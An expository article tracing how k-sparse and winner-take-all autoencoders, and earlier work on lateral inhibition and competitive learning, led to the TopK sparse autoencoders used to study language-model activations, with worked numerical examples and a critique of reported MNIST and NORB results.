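# k-Sparse and Winner-Take-All Autoencoders as Precursors of TopK Sparse Autoencoders

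## Sparse autoencoders and two kinds of sparsity

A k-sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a small, fixed number of active internal units. It computes a response for every unit, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey of the University of Toronto described the design in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), first circulated in 2013, and used it to learn features of small images. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), they instead had each unit keep its largest responses across a batch of inputs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the k-sparse autoencoder, under the name TopK, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained one with 16 million units on the internal activity of GPT-4, a large language model.

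Both rules are sparse in the sense that they set most units to zero on most inputs, but they differ in which activations they set to zero.

### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder maps an input vector x, for instance the pixel values of an image, to a vector z of activations, one for each unit of a hidden layer. (Papers on language models call these units latents.) The decoder maps z back to a reconstruction x̂ with as many entries as x. In the notation of Makhzani and Frey,

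z = f(Px + b) and x̂ = Wz + b′,

where P and W are matrices of weights, b and b′ are vectors of offsets, and f is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the squared reconstruction error ||x − x̂||², the sum of the squared differences between the input's entries and the reconstruction's. Nobody has to label the examples, since each input is its own target.

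Low error alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found structure in its data, because a network that copies its input has zero error. Early autoencoders prevented copying with a bottleneck of fewer hidden units than input dimensions, which forced them to discard some information. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their review *Representation Learning*, note that a linear autoencoder of this kind recovers the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. An overcomplete autoencoder has more hidden units than input dimensions, so it can copy the input unless it has some other constraint. One option is to corrupt the input and train the network to reconstruct the clean version. Another is to limit how many units may be active at once.

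The case for having so many units comes from the decoder. Because it is linear, the reconstruction is a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + b′,

where wⱼ is the column of W that belongs to unit j. That column is the unit's dictionary atom, and the columns together form the dictionary. A unit at zero adds nothing. Elad (2010), in *Five Lectures on Sparse and Redundant Representations Modelling of Images*, gives an example with image patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so 64 numbers each, and a dictionary of 256 atoms that are themselves small patches. If three atoms suffice to build a given patch, six numbers describe it: three positions in the dictionary and three coefficients.

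The dictionary has 256 atoms, even though 64 well-chosen ones could build any patch, because the smaller set would often need most of its atoms at once. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that sine waves describe strongly harmonic music compactly, while wavelets (short, localised waves) do better on images with sharp edges. Real signals can mix the two kinds of structure. Joining both sets gives twice as many atoms as dimensions, and a mixed signal may then need only a few from each.

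Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, apply the same decomposition to a language model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text. They hope that each atom will match one recognisable feature, so that the few units active on a given word give a readable description of the vector. Gao and colleagues reason that language models learn a great many concepts, so the dictionary must be very large.

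### The sparse coding problem

With more atoms than dimensions, an input generally has infinitely many exact representations, and one has to choose among them. Sparse coding chooses by counting. The support of z is the set of units with nonzero activation, and the size of that set is the L0 of z, written ||z||₀. (People call it the L0 "norm", although it does not meet the mathematical definition of one.) Given a dictionary W and an input x, with the offset left out, the problem is to

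minimise ||x − Wz||² subject to ||z||₀ ≤ k.

Once the support is known, ordinary least squares finds the best coefficients for those k atoms. The hard part is finding the support. The direct method is to try every set of k atoms, fit each one and keep the best. In Elad's example, with 2,000 atoms of which 15 are active, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ such sets, and at one nanosecond per fit the search would take about 7.5 × 10²⁰ years for a single input. No known shortcut always works. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large class of problems for which none are known.

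Learning a dictionary multiplies the computation needed for sparse coding. In the usual procedure, as Makhzani and Frey describe it, each round computes sparse codes for the training inputs with the current dictionary, then uses those codes to improve the dictionary. Every round therefore requires solving a new sparse coding problem for every input.

In practice people use approximations. Greedy methods build the support one atom at a time. Matching pursuit, the most basic, picks the atom that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. A cruder method, which Elad calls the thresholding algorithm, takes the inner product of the input with every atom once, sorts the results by magnitude and adds atoms in that order. A k-sparse autoencoder ranks its units in much the same way.

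The other common approach keeps the optimisation and changes the measure of sparsity. It replaces L0 with L1, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and solves

minimise ||x − Wz||² + λ||z||₁,

where λ sets the price of activity. L0 jumps from 0 to 1 the moment an entry leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so its slope gives an optimiser no guidance. L1 slopes steadily toward zero. It also makes the problem convex, which means that any local minimum is a global one. Bruckstein and colleagues describe L1 as in some sense the closest convex problem to the original. They also review a surprising body of theorems: if the atoms are sufficiently unlike one another, and if the input has a sufficiently sparse exact representation, then the L1 solution *is* the sparsest one. A learned dictionary comes with no promise of meeting those conditions.

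Even when an L1 penalty selects the right atoms, it gets their coefficients wrong. Elad works through a simple case in which the atoms are orthogonal and have unit length, so the dictionary cannot be overcomplete. The problem then splits into a separate one for each unit. Let β be the inner product of the input with one atom, and put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error for convenience. Under an L0 penalty, the best activation is either β, which adds λ to the loss, or zero, which adds β²/2. Coefficients of size at least √(2λ) therefore stay unchanged, and the rest become zero. Under an L1 penalty, coefficients between −λ and λ become zero, and the others move toward zero by λ. With λ = 1, coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.5 become 5, 2 and 0 under L0, and 4, 1 and 0 under L1. Both penalties select the same atoms here, but L1 makes their activations too small. This bias is called shrinkage,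 and Gao and colleagues give it as one reason for dropping the L1 penalty on language models.

Sparse coding is a kind of autoencoder, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Its decoder is linear, and its encoder is a computationally intensive minimisation. A sparse autoencoder in the usual sense replaces that minimisation with one pass through a trained encoder. The standard version for language models, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, has a ReLU encoder and adds λ||z||₁ to the training loss. The number of active units depends on the choice of λ and is known only after training. Keeping only the k largest activations fixes that number in advance.

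### Population and lifetime sparsity

L0 counts the units active on one input. We can also count the inputs on which one unit is active. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, 2011), a paper on learning features without labels, defines a kind of sparsity for each count, using a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Population sparsity means that each row has few nonzero entries, so few units are active on any one input. Lifetime sparsity means that each column has few nonzero entries, so each unit is active on few inputs. The names come from neuroscience, where the population is a group of neurons responding to one stimulus and the lifetime is one neuron's record over many stimuli. The paper cites earlier neuroscience work showing that the two kinds of sparsity are not necessarily correlated.

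Only a few features should be active on each image, because an image contains only a few of the objects that could appear in one. Each feature should also be active on only some images, because a feature that is active on all of them doesn't help tell them apart.

Here are the activations of four units on four inputs:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.4 |
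| x2 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| x3 | 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose we keep half of the sixteen entries. A k-sparse autoencoder with k = 2 keeps the two largest in each row, while the rule from *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, set to 50 percent, keeps the two largest in each column.

| Input | Units kept, two per row | Units kept, two per column |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
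| x2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| x3 | 1, 2 | none |
| x4 | 1, 2 | 4 |

Selection by row guarantees population sparsity, since no input can have more than two active units, but it doesn't control how many entries survive in each column. Units 1 and 2 are active on every input and units 3 and 4 on none, even though unit 3's response of 7 to x1 is larger than six of the eight surviving entries. This pattern can persist during training because the error signal that adjusts the weights passes only through the selected units. Units 3 and 4 therefore receive no correction that might help them be selected later. A unit that permanently goes unselected is called a dead unit.

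Selection by column guarantees lifetime sparsity and puts every unit to use. Makhzani and Frey present this as a main advantage of their winner-take-all rule, which trains all the atoms even at a rate of 1 percent. However, the rule does not guarantee sparsity for each input. In the table, all four units are active on x1 and none are active on x3, so the decoder can return only its fixed offset b′ for x3. The rule keeps a response of 0.4 and discards one of 5.5 because it compares each response only with others from the same unit.

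Neuroscientists have a graded measure that makes the trade visible without a cut-off. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a formula of Vinje and Gallant in both directions:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n),

where the n values r are either one unit's responses to n stimuli or the responses of n units to one stimulus. S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. For the activations that remain after selection by row, S is 0.67 across the units for x1 and 0.29 across the inputs for unit 1. After selection by column the figures are 0.31 and 0.69. For x3 under the column rule, and for unit 3 under the row rule, every response is zero and S has no value.

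Before 2013, many sparse autoencoders already encouraged column-wise sparsity with a penalty that pushed each unit's average activation toward a low target. Bengio and colleagues give 0.05 as an example. Makhzani and Frey objected in their k-sparse paper that this penalty makes each unit activate rarely over the training set but doesn't ensure that any particular input has a sparse code. The same objection applies to the column rule they introduced later.

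Having both kinds of sparsity at once also requires what Ngiam and colleagues call high dispersal, meaning that all units are about equally active overall. If most entries in every row are zero and the zeros are spread evenly over the columns, every column must contain many zeros too. Selection by row fails in the example because the activity is concentrated in two columns.

Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014), in *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, impose the strictest version. They build a target pattern in which exactly one unit is active on each input and every unit is active on equally many inputs, then train the network to match it. For each input in turn, they pick the unit with the largest activation after subtracting a penalty that grows each time that unit is picked. For the table above, the closest pattern of this kind assigns unit 2 to x1, unit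 3 to x2, unit 1 to x3 and unit 4 to x4. Unit 1 has the largest activation on all four inputs, so three of the inputs are assigned a unit other than their strongest.

On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a simple classifier reached 56.6 percent accuracy with the features of Romero and colleagues, and 53.5 percent with the same number of features from sparse filtering. This gives some support for enforcing both kinds of sparsity, but it is weak evidence about lifetime sparsity because the two methods also differ in their activation functions and in what they optimise.

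## Competitive learning and lateral inhibition before 2013

The idea that units should compete to respond comes from physiology. In the compound eyes of the horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, a cluster of receptor cells behind each facet signals along a single nerve fibre, which fires faster when the light on that facet is brighter. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalled that he had first assumed these receptor units were independent. Then he noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed the unit he was recording from, because the light was reaching neighbouring units, which inhibited it.

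This is lateral inhibition. It travels sideways through a mesh of fibres just behind the receptors, and cutting those fibres abolishes it. In one experiment two units, lit separately, fired 53 and 46 times in 1.5 seconds. Lit together at the same intensities, they fired 43 and 35 times. The amount of inhibition depended on how fast the neighbour was actually firing, so each unit affects the very output that inhibits it. One therefore has to solve for all the responses at once:

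r_p = e_p − Σ_j K_pj (r_j − r⁰_pj).

Here r_p is the response of unit p, and e_p is its excitation, the rate at which it would fire without inhibition. K_pj is the strength with which unit j inhibits unit p. The threshold r⁰_pj is the rate below which unit j has no effect on unit p, so the sum includes only units above their thresholds. In general, K falls and the threshold rises with the distance between two units. Hartline and Ratliff (1958), in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, used such equations to account quantitatively for the effects of lighting three interacting groups of receptors in different configurations.

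Both units in the two-receptor experiment lost activity, but the gap between them grew from 7 impulses to 8. Hartline saw this as a way of enhancing contrast, especially at edges. The weaker unit kept about three quarters of its activity, but stronger inhibition would silence it and leave a single winner. Suppose that both thresholds are zero and both coefficients equal K. With K = 0.8, the equations give responses of 45 and 10. With K = 0.9, the second unit falls silent and no longer inhibits the first, which fires at its uninhibited level of 53.

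### Learning by winning

Lateral inhibition determines which units respond. Competitive learning adds a rule that changes only the winning unit's weights in response to the input. David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a simple version in "Feature discovery by competitive learning", a 1985 article that also appears in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

They traced the approach to Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, an early trainable network. Around 1959 Rosenblatt wanted a perceptron to divide patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule strengthened the weights on input lines that were active in patterns the perceptron responded to, and weakened the weights on lines active in the others. Every pattern eventually ended up in the same class, because the weights could grow without limit and whichever class started with more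 patterns was reinforced more. Rosenblatt fixed this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 learning rule, which Rumelhart and Zipser adopted, fixes each unit's total weight, so learning can only redistribute it. Stephen Grossberg pointed out in 1976 that one can instead normalise the input patterns and let the weights approach the input values. In his network each unit excites itself and inhibits its neighbours, which is enough to pick out the largest of a set of inputs. Grossberg also proved that learning reaches a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or the units numerous enough. Rumelhart and Zipser mostly studied cases with many more patterns than units, where this guarantee does not apply.

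Their inputs are binary, and their units form clusters. Within a cluster, the unit with the largest weighted input outputs 1 and the others output 0. The weights into each unit are positive and sum to 1. After each input, the weight from line i to unit j changes by

Δw_ij = g (c_i/n − w_ij) if unit j wins, and by 0 if it loses,

where c_i is 1 if line i is active and 0 if not, n is the number of active lines, and g is the learning rate. The winner gives up a fraction g of every weight and shares the proceeds equally among the active lines.

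For example, suppose two units share four input lines, with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). When an input activates the first two lines, the first unit receives 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the first wins. With a learning rate of g = 0.1, each of the winner's weights loses a tenth of its value, and the weights on the two active lines then gain 0.05 each. The second unit's weights don't change. The first unit's new weights are (0.41, 0.32, 0.18, 0.09), which still sum to 1, and the same input would now give it 0.73.

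Over many inputs the weights settle where the average change is zero. If every pattern has n active lines, this happens when

w_ij = (1/n) × P(line i is active, given that unit j wins).

The weight vector is then the average of the patterns the unit wins, scaled to sum to 1. This is close to k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. It is also close to an autoencoder, because the update is a gradient step on the squared difference between the scaled input and the winner's weights. This trains a decoder in which one unit is active at a time, always with an activation of 1.

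In their simplest experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser arranged sixteen input lines as a 4 × 4 grid and used the 24 patterns that activate two adjacent points. After 400 presentations, each of two units responded to roughly half of the grid, usually with a horizontal or vertical border between the halves. The network's wiring did not represent the grid, so it could learn which lines were neighbours only from which lines were active together. With four units, three responded to compact square regions and the fourth responded to two separate regions.

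Their analysis of these patterns explains the compact shapes. The most stable arrangements minimise Σ_j B_j/N_j, where N_j is the number of patterns that unit j wins, and B_j is the number of cases in which it wins one pattern and loses another that overlaps it. Short borders keep the sum low by reducing B_j. With two units, B is the same for both, and for a given B the sum is smallest when each unit wins half of the patterns. Even without an explicit quota, competition thus pushed toward equal use of the units, which Ngiam and colleagues later called high dispersal.

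The number of units in a cluster also determined how finely the network divided its inputs. Rumelhart and Zipser drew the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as dots on a larger grid. A cluster of two units learned to tell A from B in one of the two positions, while each unit in a cluster of four learned to respond to a different pair.

Horizontal and vertical lines were harder to separate. On a 6 × 6 grid, a horizontal line shares a point with every vertical line but none with another horizontal line, so by overlap it is more similar to the vertical lines. Each of the two units came to respond to three lines of each kind, so the units did not separate the two orientations. To separate them, Rumelhart and Zipser used clusters of four units and showed an extra pattern beside each line during training, one for horizontal lines and another for vertical ones. In general, training without labels finds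 the regularities its learning rule measures, which may not be the ones the researcher cares about.

### Units that never win

Only winning units learn in a competitive network, so some units can be dead from the start. Rumelhart and Zipser ran into this problem with the letters, which left many grid points always inactive. A unit that happened to start with most of its weight on those points might never win.

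One of the two remedies they tried was leaky learning, in which the losing units also move toward the input, but at a rate about ten times lower than the winner's. In the four-line example, a learning rate of 0.01 for losing units would shift the loser's weights from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.104, 0.203, 0.297, 0.396). A unit that always loses drifts toward the average of all the inputs, and on the way it may come close enough to some of them to win.

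The other remedy gives each unit a threshold, and the unit whose input exceeds its threshold by the most wins. Every loss lowers a unit's threshold and every win raises it, so a unit that keeps losing eventually wins. The penalty that Romero and colleagues put on frequently chosen units in 2014 works in much the same way. Rumelhart and Zipser found that their two remedies led to similar behaviour, though they warned that moving thresholds could sometimes distort the competition. A unit may win because it has been idle, even though another matches the input better.

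### From one winner to several

A cluster with a single winner can distinguish only as many cases as it has units. If ten of 100 units win instead of one, the number of possible outcomes rises from 100 to about 1.7 × 10¹³. Rumelhart and Zipser obtained combinations of winners by running several clusters side by side, each with its own winner. In *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (1988), Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa instead designed a single pool of N nodes that finds the K largest of N numbers.

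They used a continuous Hopfield network, in which the nodes keep changing one another's states until the network settles. A steep S-shaped function turns each state into an output between −1 and 1. Every node inhibits every other with a weight of −1, and all receive the same constant input, 2K − N. When K outputs are near 1 and the other N − K are near −1, the outputs sum to about 2K − N, so the constant input cancels the inhibition. If too many nodes are on, the inhibition exceeds the input and pushes every node down, and if too few are on, the input pushes every node up.

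Majani and colleagues proved that this always selects the right nodes if the S-shaped function is steep enough. They showed that every stable state has exactly K positive nodes and that no node can overtake another. If two nodes' states were ever equal, they would be equal at all times, so the difference between two unequal states never changes sign. The K nodes that start highest are therefore the K that end up positive. In their example, with N = 4 and K = 2, the starting values are 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first and third nodes win.

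The K-winners network identifies the winners but discards their sizes, because all K settle at the same positive value. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the winning activations and uses them in the reconstruction. The K-winners network also learns nothing, and its inhibition has the same strength between every pair of nodes, whatever they represent.

Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, made the inhibition itself adapt. He knew the earlier work and cited Rumelhart and Zipser's article. In his network, as *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons* (2018) describes it, each unit receives connections from the inputs and inhibits all the other units. The connections from the inputs follow a form of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.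 The inhibitory connections follow an anti-Hebbian rule, so that units that often fire together come to inhibit each other more. Write y_i = 1 if unit i fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the target firing rate. The inhibition v_ij between two units and the threshold t_i of each unit then change by

Δv_ij = α (y_i y_j − p²) and Δt_i = γ (y_i − p),

where α and γ are small learning rates and v_ij cannot fall below zero.

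Suppose p is 0.1. A unit's threshold rises by 0.9γ when the unit fires and falls by 0.1γ when it does not, so the changes balance when the unit fires on one input in ten. A unit that never fires becomes steadily easier to activate, as under Rumelhart and Zipser's second remedy, but here the adjustment stops at a definite firing rate. Two units that fire independently at this rate fire together on one input in a hundred, which is p². If they fire together more often than that, the inhibition between them grows.

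The thresholds enforce lifetime sparsity, and the inhibition discourages units from duplicating one another. Population sparsity holds only on average. With 100 units and p = 0.1, an average of about ten units are active per input, but the number can vary between inputs.

According to Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020), a series of sparse coding networks followed Földiák's, first with graded firing rates and later with discrete spikes. All of them use learned lateral inhibition to reduce the correlations between outputs. A 2018 network in this series moved the inhibition into a separate population of neurons, and in simulations relatively few of these neurons were enough to decorrelate the rest well.

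### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

Földiák's inhibition depends on how often units fire together. It doesn't directly minimise the cost in the sparse coding problem. Christopher Rozell and colleagues designed a network that does, the locally competitive algorithm, in 2008. Take a dictionary whose atoms w_j have unit length, and allow only activations of zero or more. Each unit has an internal state u_j and an activation z_j = max(u_j − λ, 0), and for a given input x the state changes at a rate proportional to

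w_jᵀx − u_j − Σ_{i≠j} (w_jᵀw_i) z_i.

The first term excites the unit according to how well its atom matches the input. The second makes the unit's state decay. The third inhibits the unit by each other unit's activation, multiplied by the inner product of the two units' atoms, which measures their overlap. Units therefore compete strongly when their atoms are nearly identical and not at all when their atoms are orthogonal.

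When the network comes to rest, the rate of change is zero, and

u_j = w_jᵀx − Σ_{i≠j} (w_jᵀw_i) max(u_i − λ, 0).

This has the same form as Hartline's equation for the crab's eye, with the match to the input as the excitation, overlap as the inhibitory coefficient and λ as the threshold. It also solves the L1 version of sparse coding, which minimises ½||x − Wz||² + λ||z||₁ over non-negative activations. For an active unit, u_j = z_j + λ, and substituting this gives w_jᵀ(x − Wz) = λ. For an inactive unit, the same inner product is at most λ. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum. Other threshold functions correspond to other penalties.

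An example shows how this differs from sorting the units and keeping only the top ones. Atoms 1 and 2 overlap by 0.8, atom 3 is orthogonal to both, and the input is 10 times atom 1 plus 5 times atom 3.

| | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that built the input | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Inner product with the input | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Two largest kept | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Locally competitive algorithm, λ = 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

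Atom 2 was not used to make the input, but it matches the input better than atom 3 does because it resembles atom 1. Sorting therefore selects atoms 1 and 2, and the squared reconstruction error is 89. Even with the best coefficients for those two atoms, the error would be 25, because neither can reproduce atom 3's contribution. In the locally competitive algorithm, unit 1's activity of 9 inhibits unit 2 by 7.2, leaving unit 2 at 0.8, below the threshold. The network selects the correct atoms, 1 and 3, with an error of 2, all of which comes from L1 shrinkage.

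The K-winners network would produce the same error as sorting, because its uniform inhibition preserves the starting order. Inhibition based on overlap can change the order, because it weakens a unit when another active unit already accounts for the part of the input that the first unit matches. This is slower, since the network has to settle for every input, whereas ranking the units takes one pass. Makhzani and Frey write the overlaps between different atoms as a matrix, H = WᵀW − I, and treat their effect on the ranking as noise, which is 8 for atom 2 in this example.

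### Winner-take-all blocks in trained networks

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues added competition to networks trained by backpropagation, by then the usual method. They divided each hidden layer into small blocks, typically of two units, and in each block set every unit except the one with the highest value to zero. The blocks work like Rumelhart and Zipser's clusters, except that the winner outputs its actual value instead of 1 and learns from the error on a labelled task.

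On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.28 percent of the test images. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers of *Compete to Compute*, the researchers compared this with the best reported figures for similar networks with other activation functions, 1.43 percent for ReLU and 1.60 percent for sigmoid units. The difference from ReLU is 15 of the 10,000 test images. Sampling error at this error rate is about 0.11 percentage points, so the gap is suggestive at best.

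One reviewer thought the method might be an important discovery. Another was unimpressed by the results on MNIST, where the method beat one competitor by two images and lost to an ordinary convolutional network by two. This reviewer thought only the result on classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews was good.

*Compete to Compute* also reported that its network forgot less than others when the training data changed. The experiment trained each network until it reached a set likelihood and then switched the data. A reviewer objected that a network that learns the new data more easily reaches the target after less training, so it has less opportunity to overwrite what it had learned from the old data. The objection seems right, and the reply promised further experiments but did not answer it.

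Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder first circulated in the same year. Neither the k-sparse paper nor their winner-take-all paper cites von der Malsburg, Grossberg, Rumelhart and Zipser, Földiák, the K-winners network, the locally competitive algorithm or *Compete to Compute*. The links traced here are therefore shared ideas rather than citations. Of the methods the winner-take-all paper discusses, the closest is the maxout network, in which a group of units passes on only its largest value, through the same outgoing weights whichever unit produced it. The k-sparse paper took its selection rule from signal processing, where iterative thresholding was already used to recover sparse signals.

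## The k-sparse autoencoder of 2013

By 2013 several groups had reported that sparse features made classifiers more accurate. Their methods usually combined sparsity with something else, such as a special activation function, random sampling of hidden units or an extra penalty in the loss, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sparsity. To test sparsity by itself, Makhzani and Frey took a linear autoencoder and added only one step, which was to keep only the k largest activations.

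They also had a practical aim, which was a method fast enough for data sets too large for conventional sparse coding.

### One training step

The encoder and decoder share a single weight matrix W, an arrangement known as tied weights. Column wⱼ is the dictionary atom of unit j, and the encoder uses the same column to compute that unit's activation. For each training input x, the algorithm has four steps:

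1. Compute the activation of every unit, z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Find the k largest entries of z and set the others to zero. The surviving units form the support Γ.
3. Reconstruct the input as x̂ = Wz + b′ and compute the squared error ||x − x̂||².
4. Adjust the weights and offsets by gradient descent, sending the error signal back only through the units in Γ.

Suppose the input is (1, 2), the offsets are zero, k is 2, and the three atoms are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The activations are 1, 2.2 and 2, so the encoder keeps units 2 and 3. The reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1.32, 3.76). Its second entry is far too large because the two atoms overlap, and the squared error is 3.2.

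Let r = x − x̂ be the remaining error. Gradient descent moves each selected atom in the direction

zⱼr + (wⱼᵀr)x,

which is the gradient of the squared error divided by −2. The first term corrects the atom as part of the decoder, and the second corrects it as part of the encoder. With a learning rate of 0.01, unit 2's atom becomes (0.554, 0.659) and unit 3's becomes (−0.048, 0.859). The squared error on the same input falls to 0.45. Unit 1's atom doesn't move at all, even though units 1 and 3 would have rebuilt the input exactly with their original atoms.

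Selection is the only nonlinear step. For a given support, the network computes

x̂ = W_Γ(W_Γᵀx + b_Γ) + b′,

where W_Γ contains only the selected atoms and b_Γ their offsets. This is a fixed matrix times the input, plus a constant, so two images with the same support go through the same linear map. Images with different supports go through different maps, and with 1,000 units and k = 25 there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁹ possible supports. Without selection there would be only one map, and the network could simply copy its input.

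Selection works like a threshold set at the kth largest activation for each input. The selected activations are not shrunk, and there is no penalty weight λ to tune. There is also no ReLU, so a negative activation could be selected if fewer than k were positive, although this is unlikely with hundreds of units.

### Lowering k during training

A small k causes a problem early in training. Some units happen to respond more strongly than others to a group of images, so they are selected, learn from those images and keep being selected. Makhzani and Frey compare this to k-means clustering. The units that are not selected may end up dead.

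Their remedy was to start with a k large enough for every unit to take part in training. On MNIST, they lowered k linearly from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and kept it at 15 for the second half. In a run of 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, k would be about 57 after 25 epochs. If all 1,000 units were selected equally often, each would be active on 10 percent of the images at the start and 1.5 percent at the end.

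The schedule gives units a better start but doesn't help a unit that stops winning later. Rumelhart and Zipser's 1985 remedies, leaky learning and moving thresholds, help a losing unit at any point in training. The schedule also may not suit every application. In one application, e2eml.school's *k-sparse layer for neural networks* found that a variation of it didn't work well and instead made rarely selected units learn faster when they won, though this is only one person's experience.

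### From strokes to whole digits

The value of k also affects what the atoms look like. With k = 100 on MNIST, they are small pieces of strokes. At k = 40 the strokes are longer, and at k = 10 many of the atoms resemble whole digits. The active units together have to reproduce the whole image, so when there are fewer of them, each has to cover more of it.

Makhzani and Frey found that features between these extremes worked best with a simple classifier. A short piece of a stroke can occur in many digits, and a linear classifier can't assemble such pieces into shapes because it only adds up the evidence from each feature. Features that resemble whole digits don't separate an image into parts, so an oddly written 7 may match none of them well even if each of its strokes is ordinary.

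They thought that the very local features could still be useful for initialising a deep network, whose later layers could combine them.

### Keeping more units at test time

After training, Makhzani and Frey gave the classifier the αk largest activations instead of the k largest, choosing α ≥ 1 on validation data. They reported that this worked slightly better. Their best MNIST result used k = 25 and α = 3, so the classifier received 75 active units per image. Their best result on NORB, a set of toy photographs, used k = 150 and α = 2, or 300 active units. The k they reported is therefore the number of units active during training, and the L0 of the features they tested was two or three times as large.

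Using one rule for learning the dictionary and another for computing features had a precedent. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, combined different training methods with different encoders to see which mattered more. When sparse coding computed the features, almost any method of building the dictionary gave good results, even using randomly chosen training examples as atoms. A much simpler encoder, the soft threshold, was often competitive whichever dictionary they used. A soft threshold subtracts a constant from each response and sets negative results to zero.

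The αk rule still has a sharp cut-off, since it keeps the last selected unit at full strength and drops the next one entirely. Phil Bachman, who commented on the paper during its public review, suggested a gradual version. It multiplies each activation by the probability that it would rank among the top k if each of the other units had a 50 percent chance of being switched off. With k = 25, the 25 strongest units keep their full activations, the 50th keeps half of its activation, and the 75th keeps about 0.2 percent. The αk rule with α = 3 keeps all 75 at full strength. Bachman's multipliers depend only on rank, so one could calculate them in advance and apply them with almost no extra computation.

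### Digits and toys

Makhzani and Frey tested their features on two sets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. NORB has 24,300 training examples and as many test examples. Each example is a pair of photographs of a toy animal, human figure, aeroplane, truck or car, taken from two slightly different viewpoints. After each photograph is cropped and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a pair has 2,048 pixels.

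Makhzani and Frey first trained an autoencoder without labels, then fixed its weights and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on its features. Because every method used the same classifier, differences in error should come from the features.

The comparison included two other ways of preventing an autoencoder from copying its input. During training, a denoising autoencoder must reconstruct the whole image from a version with 20 percent of the pixels blanked out, and a dropout autoencoder must work with a random half of its hidden units switched off. Both methods use all the pixels and hidden units after training.

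On MNIST, the k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 units had an error rate of 1.35 percent. The winner-take-all paper by Makhzani and Frey also lists this result, beside the figure for dropout and denoising together.

| Training method | Error (percent) | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse, k = 25 | 1.35 | 135 |
| Dropout and denoising together | 1.60 | 160 |
| Dropout | 1.80 | 180 |
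| Denoising | 1.95 | 195 |
| k-sparse, k = 10 | 2.10 | 210 |

The k-sparse autoencoder had the lowest error at k = 25 and the highest at k = 10, so its advantage depended on choosing k well. If we treat the errors of two methods as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly 0.17 percentage points. The lead over dropout alone is more than two and a half times that, which is fairly convincing, but the lead over dropout and denoising together is only about one and a half times that and could be chance.

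On NORB, with 4,000 units, the error was 8.6 percent at k = 150, against 9.5 percent for the denoising autoencoder, a difference of about 220 of the 24,300 test images. But these images show only 25 different toys, photographed from many angles under several kinds of lighting. A method that happens to do badly on one toy could get hundreds of images wrong, so the test set provides much less evidence than 24,300 unrelated images would.

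A reviewer asked how Makhzani and Frey had reimplemented the dropout and denoising autoencoders. Makhzani replied that they had searched for the best dropout rate and noise level, and that their results agreed with those in the original papers. This makes it less likely that the gap is due to poorly tuned baselines.

It is harder to tell which part of the method was responsible. The k-sparse features came from a different dictionary and a different encoder than the denoising or dropout features, since only the k-sparse autoencoder discarded most of its activations at test time. Coates and Ng's findings give good reason to suspect the encoder. Applying the αk rule to the denoising autoencoder's dictionary would have helped separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

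### After fine-tuning

Makhzani and Frey also used their autoencoders to initialise deep classifiers. They trained one k-sparse autoencoder on the images and a second on the features of the first, then used both sets of weights as starting values for the first two layers of a network. Finally, they adjusted all the weights using the labels, a step called fine-tuning.

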